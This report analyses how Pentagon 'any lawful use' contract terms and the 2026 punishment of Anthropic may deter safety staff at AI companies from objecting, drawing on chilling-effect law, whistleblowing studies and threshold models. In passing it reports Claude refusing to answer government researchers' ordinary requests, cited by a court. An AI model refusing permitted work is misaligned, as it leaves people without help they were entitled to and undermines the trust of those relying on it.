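# How government contracts can deter safety objections inside AI companies

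## What is a chilling effect on safety advocacy?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from legitimate speech because they expect to suffer for it, whether or not anyone ever punishes them. The term comes from American free-speech law, and it fits the question of whether staff at AI companies who see a danger in a lawful use of their models still say so. That question became pressing in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) made military business depend on the companies accepting "any lawful use" of their models.

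Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company hears from a colleague that the company may soon sell its model to a military with no limits on its use except the law. She has spent a year testing the model and doesn't trust it to help choose targets. She starts an email to her manager, then remembers that the contract is large, that her manager's boss is negotiating it, and that her performance review is in six weeks. Nobody has told her to keep quiet, but she closes the draft. Whether this is a chilling effect depends on why she closed it, which an outside observer can't tell.

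Internal safety advocacy is any attempt by a company's staff to prevent or limit a use of its AI that they think is dangerous or wrong. Safety researchers study how a model can fail or do harm, and build ways to prevent it. Policy staff work out what the company should allow, and deal with governments and regulators. They also write the usage policy, which sets the company's rules on what customers may do with its models. A usage policy can be stricter than the law, for instance by banning forms of surveillance that no statute forbids.

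The timing of a safety objection matters more in military work than elsewhere, because employees may have no chance to object after the contract is signed. On an ordinary commercial service, a company can look for signs of abuse and close an account. But in a classified deployment, the model runs on secret government networks, and the developer sees little or nothing of how it is used. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that a researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, described colleagues' unease about uses they could neither see nor verify.

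### From free-speech law to the office

The legal scholar Paul Freund first used the phrase "chilling effect" in a 1951 article, according to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022). A year later, a Supreme Court justice wrote of "chill" in a case about a state that required its public employees to swear a loyalty oath. By 1964 the Court was applying the same reasoning to libel. Justice William Brennan wrote that if critics of officials must prove every assertion in court, some will keep quiet about things that are true, because they doubt they can prove them or can't afford to try.

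Lawyers still start from the theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which treats chill as a kind of deterrence. A person weighs the risk of punishment and decides not to speak, even though the speech is lawful. Much of this deterrence comes from uncertainty, since someone who knows she is within her rights may still fear that a court will get it wrong. The lawfulness of the speech separates chill from the deterrence that sensible rules are meant to produce. A company that deters its staff from leaking military secrets is not chilling speech in this sense, because the leak would be unlawful.

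Schauer's list of punishments, as Penney quotes it, runs from fines and prison to "deprivation of governmental benefit". A lost contract comes close to that last item, but the company would lose the contract, while the researcher would censor herself. The government's pressure would have to reach her through the company's leadership. Such indirect pressure can fit the legal concept, since Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as an indirect result of government action that deters a speaker without forbidding the speech. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so inside a company "chilling effect" describes how people behave and does not by itself give anyone a legal claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already applies the same metaphor to plants where workers hold back safety concerns.

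Penney calls the deterrence theory empirically weak. He argues that people often don't know the law, and that a large body of psychology suggests they don't run the cost-benefit analysis that Schauer's account requires. Reviews of research on criminal punishment describe its deterrent effect as "modest to negligible". Penney proposes that chill works mainly through conformity, with people in uncertain situations looking for the norm and following it. On this view, chill produces agreeable speech as well as silence. Without weighing costs and benefits, the researcher notices that no one else on the team has complained, and drafts a helpful note about deployment instead of an objection.

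Some of this criticism applies less well to the workplace, because an employee usually knows who decides her pay, even if would-be offenders may have only a vague idea of the criminal code. Penney's point about conformity seems harder to dismiss, as does his prediction that more personal threats have a stronger chilling effect. A government threat against a company is very impersonal for any one researcher, so it should affect her mainly when someone closer to her makes it personal, such as a manager who remarks that her project depends on the contract.

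### Exit, voice, dissent and whistleblowing

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for what she could do instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that members of a declining organisation have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from within, which he called voice. He described loyalty as an attachment that delays exit and gives voice a chance to work. Here, voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, not just complaining to a friend.

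Exit and voice also depend on each other, because managers have more reason to listen to people who could easily leave. A former Google employee who resigned in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened tech workers' influence. If she is right, a worse job market can discourage employees from speaking up even when nobody at the company threatens them.

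The kind of objection the researcher is making also depends on what she writes in her email. If she writes that the model misreads blurred images and that its error rate is too high for targeting, she is making a technical safety report, which is an ordinary part of her job. Management can accept all of it and still sign the contract. If she writes that the company should not sell the model on these terms even if it worked perfectly, she is dissenting from a policy that is, as far as anyone knows, lawful. If she finds that the company told the customer the model had passed tests it failed, and she reports this to the legal department, she is whistleblowing, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation.

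The line between dissent and whistleblowing is not firm. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, gave the most widely used definition of whistleblowing, which is members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to act. Their definition excludes attempts to change an organisation's legitimate actions, but they let the whistleblower judge what is legitimate. A researcher who thinks unrestricted military use is immoral could therefore call herself a whistleblower, while her employer could use the same definition to call her a member of staff who dislikes a business decision. The 2026 disputes were largely about uses that the law permits, so most of the objections in them were either dissent or borderline cases.

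De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, defines whistleblowing as something a person does alone and protest as something a group does; either can happen inside or outside the organisation. By this definition, an open letter from staff is a protest. The distinction is useful because people who sign a letter have colleagues objecting alongside them, unlike a lone objector. But De Maria also defines a whistleblower as someone who discloses wrongdoing and suffers for it. That definition cannot be used to measure how often objectors suffer, because it counts only those who do. In this report, retaliation means harm done to an employee because he or she raised a concern, from dismissal to a stalled career, and whether it happened is an open question in each case.

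### Four reasons for silence

The researcher may have closed her draft out of fear. A chilling effect, in the strict sense, occurs when someone wants to object and thinks it might do some good, but stays silent because she expects to suffer for it.

She may have thought that objecting would change nothing. This belief, called futility, silences even people who are not afraid. Or nobody may have told her about the sale, so she never started the email. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many staff did not know about Google's Pentagon deal because the company had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. Finally, she may agree with the decision. Many thoughtful people believe that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool, or that soldiers should have the best models available.

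A little arithmetic helps to keep these apart. Near and Miceli borrow from motivation theory the idea that people act on the likelihood of each outcome and on how much they want or dread it. In its barest form, the researcher speaks if

*p × B > q × C*

where *p* is the chance that her objection changes the decision, *B* is how much she would value the change, *q* is the chance of reprisal and *C* is what the reprisal would cost her. Fear means that *q* or *C* is high. Futility means that *p* is close to zero, in which case even a small risk is enough to stop her. If she agrees with the sale, *B* is zero or negative. If she doesn't know about it, she never gets as far as the sum. The formula inherits the weakness that Penney found in Schauer, and it omits the satisfaction of having spoken at all, which leads some people to object when they are certain to lose. It does show why protection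 from reprisal, taken alone, may change little: it lowers *q* and does nothing for *p*.

There is some evidence that *p* matters more. Near and Miceli report a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which randomly sampled 12,000 federal employees across 15 departments and agencies. About 65% responded. When asked what would most encourage them to report wrongdoing, about 80% put effectiveness among their two most important considerations, while about 40% put protection from retaliation there. The respondents were civil servants, who are harder to dismiss than most private employees, and the survey asked about wrongdoing rather than policy. People may also find it more flattering to say that they would be ignored than that they would be scared. Even so, respondents chose effectiveness about twice as often, which makes it hard to treat futility as a minor deterrent compared with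 fear.

Contract pressure can also keep employees silent because they think objecting is futile or don't know about the deal, though neither is a chilling effect proper. If refusing a contract would seriously hurt the company, its leaders may decide before a researcher's email could reach them, and she may suspect this. If they negotiate in secret, most staff will learn about the deal from the news. Silence that reflects agreement needs no remedy, but Penney's account leaves open the possibility that people who have adjusted to a norm for long enough may sincerely report that they agree with it.

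Staff whose objections management overruled belong to none of these groups, because they did speak up. Their defeat may persuade colleagues that objecting is pointless, but it isn't evidence that anyone was too frightened to object.

### How anyone could tell

Objections that people keep to themselves leave no record, and journalists can quote only people who spoke, so most evidence of a chilling effect comes from the people it affected least. The DeepMind researcher, for example, asked for anonymity in order to speak freely, which suggests they expected to be harmed by being named, but they still talked to a reporter.

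American courts have struggled with the same problem for decades. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, shows that the Supreme Court has never settled on a test. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of protest groups during the Vietnam War, the Court held that a "subjective" chill was not enough to bring a lawsuit. In 2013 it ruled the same way against lawyers and journalists who had curbed their calls abroad for fear of government interception. They could not show that anyone had listened in, because the agency doesn't tell people when it does. Employees worried about a classified deployment are in a similar position. Yet the Court let a film exhibitor sue because he could show that a government label on his films was likely to damage his reputation and career. *Chill* argues that the surveillance rulings were wrong, since people censored themselves in all these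 cases. The Court's distinction is still useful for a factual inquiry, because a person's report of feeling chilled is stronger evidence when speaking up would expose them to an identifiable harm.

Counting objections is not enough to show a chilling effect either. Nolan reports that thousands of Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven in 2018, and that the open letter of 2026 had drawn around a thousand names. Fear may have contributed to the drop, but so may other causes. Some staff had not heard of the letter, and by one former employee's account Google had shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that once made organising easy. Others may have thought the letter hopeless or changed their minds about military work.

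An anonymous survey could separate them, provided that it reached the people who kept quiet. Miceli and Near (1985) show that this is feasible in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*. They collected questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations and compared those who had reported wrongdoing they saw with those who had seen it but not reported it. A version for AI companies would ask whether people knew of the contract, what they thought of it, whom they told and what they expected to happen. Whom they told matters because, as De Maria notes, employees who lack a trusted supervisor or a culture of free speech tend to take their dissent to their peers, so managers may not hear it.

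A second test is to track objections over time. If fear suppresses them, they should fall when objecting becomes riskier and recover when it becomes safer. Penney cites his own earlier work, which found a chilling effect on Wikipedia use after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance, and a similar finding by other researchers for Google searches. Such studies don't rely on people admitting to self-censorship. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be to compare its log of internal concerns before and after the government punished a firm for refusing its terms. But outsiders rarely see such logs, and so much else changes in the industry from month to month that the effect would be hard to isolate.

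Documented reprisals would show that objecting has real consequences, but not that other people stayed silent because of them. A lack of reprisals would prove little, since a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. Comparing companies would help more. If contract pressure chills objection, staff at companies that depend on military business should hold back more than staff with similar views at companies that don't. The comparison needs staff with similar views because people choose their employers, and those who dislike defence work may already have gone elsewhere.

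It would count against the hypothesis if anonymous surveys found that most of the quiet staff knew about the contract and approved of it, or if objections kept coming at the same rate after the stakes rose. If staff were just as quiet at firms with no government contracts to lose, that would suggest ordinary office caution. People might also keep objecting, but more politely. Suneal Bedi found roughly this in a study of chilled speech. The tone changed with no observable loss of substance, and he suggests that the result may sometimes be an improvement. This is less reassuring in a safety review, because a manager may treat "I have some questions about this use" quite differently from "we should not do this".

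## What does the government ask AI companies to give up, and what does refusal cost?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, told his department to use AI models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the order in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). (The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since 2025.) Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

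An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. The policy still applies to everyone else, so a bank using the same model has to follow rules that the military does not.

Other parts of the memo also affect safety teams. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend). He wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing future models. A safety team that asks for two months to test the military version would hurt its company's chances of winning the contract. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

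### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before Hegseth signed the memo. The fullest account of their dispute is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million staff access to leading models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions.

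Anthropic's policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

From December to March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI makes possible. A better model might remove the weapons objection, which is close to an ordinary technical safety report, but would make the surveillance objection,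 which is dissent from a policy, more pressing. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the supplier's use in military contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential for defence. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats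 were inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Within a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others, had cut off Claude or refused permission to use it. The Pentagon's formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here".

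Michael had argued in a four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. In a later court declaration, he explained that this complaint referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to its technology being used in those operations.

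During the lawsuit the government also relied on a message from Amodei to his employees, which a news site had obtained. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's rival Pentagon deal as "safety theater". Because the government used both a question to a business partner and a message to colleagues against the company, a cautious lawyer at any AI company could conclude that staff should put fewer of their doubts in writing.

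### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The challenge to the designation under this law went to Judge Lin in California, who in late March blocked both the designation and Trump's order while the case continued. AP (2026) reported that the government appealed. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that outside parties had described "the chilling of open discussion about important topics in AI safety". She was summarising briefs from groups that had taken a side, and the harm she described was to public discussion rather than to discussion inside companies.

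In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had read Section 3252 too broadly. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was running it. It still claimed that Anthropic could not be trusted, based largely on the company's public criticism. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. She also included among the undisputed facts that the government's actions had chilled speech, though that doesn't by itself show that employees kept objections from their managers.

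The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", with no mention of an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. They also found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

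Judge Lin had examined much of the same record and found far less support for the government's case. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court deferred more to the government and applied a broader law, so both rulings could in principle be right.

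The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic was being punished for. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. That would mean a company can criticise the government freely as long as it accepts the term. But if an employee persuades her managers to refuse the term, the company will be doing what the court has allowed the government to penalise.

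By late November 2026 one designation was blocked and the other was in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Judge Lin's injunction is permanent, but advises military contractors to keep treating the surviving designation as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael showed no sign of wanting to settle. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, he answered "definitely",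 according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan site's account of the interview.

### How much of the pressure is money?

The contract that Anthropic stood to lose was small relative to its revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract accounted for at most about 0.7% of it.

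The designation threatened much larger losses than the contract itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the Washington case, records that Anthropic presented evidence of potential cancellations worth "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars". Press reports have put the possible loss as high as $5 billion, 25 times the value of the military contract and more than a third of a year's revenue at the February rate. Even a $1 billion loss would be five times the value of the contract.

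Anthropic made these estimates itself while asking judges for emergency relief, which gave it every reason to estimate high. No court has awarded it damages. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. But the estimates would have to be too high by a very large factor for the lost sale to matter more than the threat.

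Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" could also have cut off Anthropic's suppliers. AI companies rent large amounts of computing power, often from firms that also sell to the military. SpaceX has signed a Pentagon agreement to put AI on classified networks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, which cites Anthropic's filings, SpaceX has also agreed to supply Anthropic with computing worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Read literally, Hegseth's February post would have forced SpaceX to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had to go to court, where Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose what she called a "secondary boycott".

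Anthropic survived its refusal, and raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The next company facing an ultimatum could conclude that it can survive refusing too, though it might reasonably doubt that it would get the same judge or investors. Executives negotiating with the Pentagon in the spring did not know how the lawsuits or the listing would turn out.

The threat's effect on other companies is harder to judge. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its competitors had never raised its concerns, and if he was right, they did not need to be threatened into accepting the government's terms. The punishment also did not silence every company. AP lists Microsoft among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and Microsoft still signed a Pentagon agreement in May. The threat may matter more later, if a company that has already accepted "any lawful use"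 finds a particular use alarming and remembers what happened to Anthropic.

### What the other companies accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The announcement described the permitted uses as "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, which is plausible but has not been checked against the contracts.

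Accounts of Google's agreement conflict over whether it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agreement reportedly says the model "should not be used for" them. Lawyers normally create a binding duty by writing "shall not" or "may not" and specifying what happens after a breach, whereas "should not" usually expresses an expectation. A court might treat the phrase as binding if the rest of the contract supported that reading, but alongside a clause that permits any lawful use, it would be a weak basis for claiming a breach. On the wording alone, Google has discouraged these uses without forbidding them. Anthropic's policy did forbid them, which would at least have given the company grounds to object or withdraw if it had learned of a violation.

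A company can also build limits into the model, by training it to refuse some requests or by adding filters that block them. The Pentagon has sought to weaken these limits too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an updated contract with the same version number.

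OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. According to its spokesperson, the document was an early draft, and the Pentagon removed the language when OpenAI objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Either way, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI's account is right, a company objected to a term bearing on safety, got it removed, and kept its contract.

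The Pentagon was firmest in refusing to give companies a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and Michael accused the company of wanting an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin traced this accusation to a December 2025 meeting. By Michael's account, Anthropic said there that the department would have to call it in real time to get authorisation for an exception to one of its limits. She described this as an offer to permit exceptions, while Michael saw it as giving a software company a say over military operations.

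One of the companies in the May agreements told reporters that its contract requires human oversight "in certain situations", according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. The value of that requirement depends on who decides which situations count. A company that cannot see or veto how the Pentagon uses its technology will have to rely on the Pentagon's account of whether the requirement is being met.

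The Pentagon wants to hear about the dangers of AI from the people who build it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records of the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which scheduled the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the department could avoid being surprised by new models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the contracts' claims about the labs' forecasting skill were dubious. Even good forecasts are only advice, because a company that has accepted "any lawful use" can warn the Pentagon that a use is dangerous but can't forbid it.

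### What safety staff can no longer see

Suppose an analyst at a government agency buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to list every American who attended three particular demonstrations. On Anthropic's commercial service, automatic safeguards might flag the request and sometimes block it. Staff could then change the safeguards to catch similar requests.

If the analyst works on a classified network, almost none of this happens. According to evidence Judge Lin accepted, the government version of Claude includes a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The usage policy is only a promise by the customer, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. After delivering the model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers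 test each new model before approving it, while Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback.

This deprives a safety researcher of most of the evidence she would normally use to make an objection. Unless the military tells her, she can't know how often people misuse the model or how often it gets things wrong in the field. If she suspects that soldiers are relying on it for something it does badly, she can't check. She can influence the outcome only before delivery, while she can still test the model and help train it.

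The D.C. Circuit's ruling may put pressure on that stage too. As Mondaq summarises it, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter the model afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. Judge Lin had found that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, because Anthropic has to train a new model and the Pentagon tests it before use. If the majority's reasoning stands, a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may add to the evidence that her company is a supply-chain risk.

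### Who should decide?

The government's case starts from the principle that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic accepts this principle, as Amodei said in his February statement. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law or cut off money for a weapon, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive. Hegseth used the phrase "unelected tech executives" to make this point. If the company forbids something that Congress has allowed, it is making national policy without a mandate, however good its intentions.

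The limits could also cause practical problems. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are vague terms, and an officer planning an operation would have to guess how a company's lawyers might read them. If several vendors each banned different uses, the officer would have to remember which model could help with which task. The limits would also affect other companies' products, since military contractors build tools on top of models like Claude. Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, and that a model they can't use for that work leaves a gap in the supply chain. He described broader restrictions than the two over which the talks with Anthropic had collapsed.

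Thayer (2026) makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a company supplies something the military depends on and reserves control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure it will be available when they need it.

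This worry about reliability is reasonable, but "any lawful use" does little to address it. Training can make a model refuse to answer in the middle of a battle, but a usage policy can't, and changing the contract won't remove the trained refusal. To deal with refusals, the Pentagon has to test the model beforehand, which it already does, or ask for one that refuses less, as it did with OpenAI. "Any lawful use" mainly settles who decides what the military may attempt.

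Critics reply that the law leaves that decision almost entirely to the Pentagon. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite the rule it has to follow. Federal agencies have for years bought location data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that constitutional limits on searches don't apply to purchases. The analyst with the list of demonstrators may therefore be acting lawfully at every step. Congress passed most of the relevant laws without anticipating a machine that could read everyone's records at once.

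Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should fix inadequate laws, and that Anthropic has no more right than anyone else to fill the gaps. But until Congress acts, "any lawful use" leaves that job to the Pentagon's own lawyers, working on networks that outsiders can't inspect. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that Congress and the public often can't tell whether these systems are used within the laws of war, and that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor them. The department has also sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of civilian harm. This weakens the argument for leaving these decisions to elected government, because that argument depends on elected officials being able to see what they are responsible for.

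A company's limits would be a poor substitute for that oversight, since the company can't see the uses either. Those limits could still give government lawyers a reason to hesitate, and give a company that learned of a violation from the press a reason to withdraw. Informed people, no doubt including some who work at AI companies, disagree about whether this is worth the uncertainty it causes commanders. The punishment is much harder to defend. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. If Hegseth had accepted the offer, refusing would have cost Anthropic a contract worth about five days of its revenue.

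## Why would an employee who objects stay silent?

Hegseth threatened a company, not its staff, so his threat can silence a safety researcher only by changing what she expects to happen if she objects. One way to follow that change is to put numbers into the inequality *p × B > q × C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the value of success, *q* is the chance of retaliation, and *C* is the harm from retaliation.

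### The price of one objection

Suppose a researcher who objects to a sale holds $1.5 million in unvested shares, which she forfeits if she leaves the company before a certain date. She thinks there is a 5% risk that objecting will lose her the job, and the shares with it, so her expected loss is $75,000. If she thinks she has a 5% chance of stopping the sale, she should speak only if stopping it is worth more than $1.5 million to her, because 5% of $1.5 million is $75,000. If her chance is only 0.5%, stopping it has to be worth more than $15 million.

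Contract pressure can change both sides of the inequality. Executives who have watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic have more reason to sign regardless of what their staff think, so *p* falls. A manager whose own team depends on the deal has more reason to resent the email, so *q* rises. The table shows the same researcher, with the same shares, in four situations.

| Situation | Chance of success | Risk of retaliation | What the change must be worth to her |
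|---|---|---|---|
| No contract pressure | 5% | 5% | $1.5 million |
| Executives think refusing would endanger the company | 0.5% | 5% | $15 million |
| Her manager also depends on the deal | 0.5% | 10% | $30 million |
| The company then protects objectors well, but executives still won't budge | 0.5% | 1% | $3 million |

In the second situation, the risk of retaliation is no higher, but the employee has to care ten times as much before she will object. A lower chance of success can cause that increase by itself. In the fourth, the company has cut the risk of retaliation by nine-tenths, yet she still has to care twice as much as she did at the start. Objecting takes effort even when there is no risk, and someone who is sure of losing may not want to spend three weekends on a memo.

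These calculations oversimplify. They treat a 5% chance of losing $1.5 million as equal to a $75,000 bill, when most people with a mortgage would much rather pay the bill. They also measure the benefit by what she would personally give up for it. She doesn't have $15 million, so she can't value the decision at that amount by this measure, even if she is certain that lives depend on it.

The inequality also leaves out duty, anger and loyalty. Duty or anger may lead an employee to object whatever the odds. Loyalty could lead her to speak up because she cares about the company, or to keep quiet because objecting feels like a betrayal.

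The economist Timur Kuran offers a way to include some of this. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. He assumed that an ordinary citizen has too little influence to affect the outcome and therefore ignores it. What she weighs instead is how others will treat her for taking a side against the damage to her integrity if she takes the wrong one. In the researcher's case, that means adding a term for integrity:

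*p × B + I > q × C*

If keeping quiet would trouble her as much as losing $100,000, she objects even when *p* is zero and objecting has an expected cost of $75,000. In an interview with Mounk, Kuran said that this discomfort varies from person to person and with the circumstances. That would help explain why two colleagues with the same shares and the same opinion of a contract can behave differently.

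### Who signs first?

The risk the researcher faces also depends on how many colleagues object with her, because a company can sideline one critic more easily than three hundred. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example and suggesting strikes as another. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she joined too, which is the point at which she thinks the benefits start to outweigh the drawbacks. The model works equally well with numbers of people.

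Suppose ten researchers are considering a letter against a military contract, and each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must sign before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the colleague with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have signed. If every threshold rises by one, the average increases only from 4.5 to 5.5, but nobody is willing to sign first, so nobody signs.

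Granovetter wrote the process as an equation:

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

Here *r(t)* is the share of the group that has joined by round *t*, and *F* gives the share whose thresholds are at or below *r(t)*. The process stops when another round would add nobody, which happens at ten signatures in the first version of the letter and at zero in the second.

Contract pressure could plausibly cause this kind of small, general rise in thresholds, because it makes being one of the first few names look riskier to everyone at once. Some people would also start with higher thresholds. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than teachers with it, and a researcher whose visa depends on her job is in a similar position to the untenured teachers.

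Resignations can also keep objectors silent. In the original group of ten, if the person with threshold 0 has already quit in protest, none of the other nine signs the letter. If the person with threshold 4 has quit instead, only four people sign. An employee who leaves on principle may therefore make it harder for those who remain to object, although her departure could also anger them enough to lower their thresholds.

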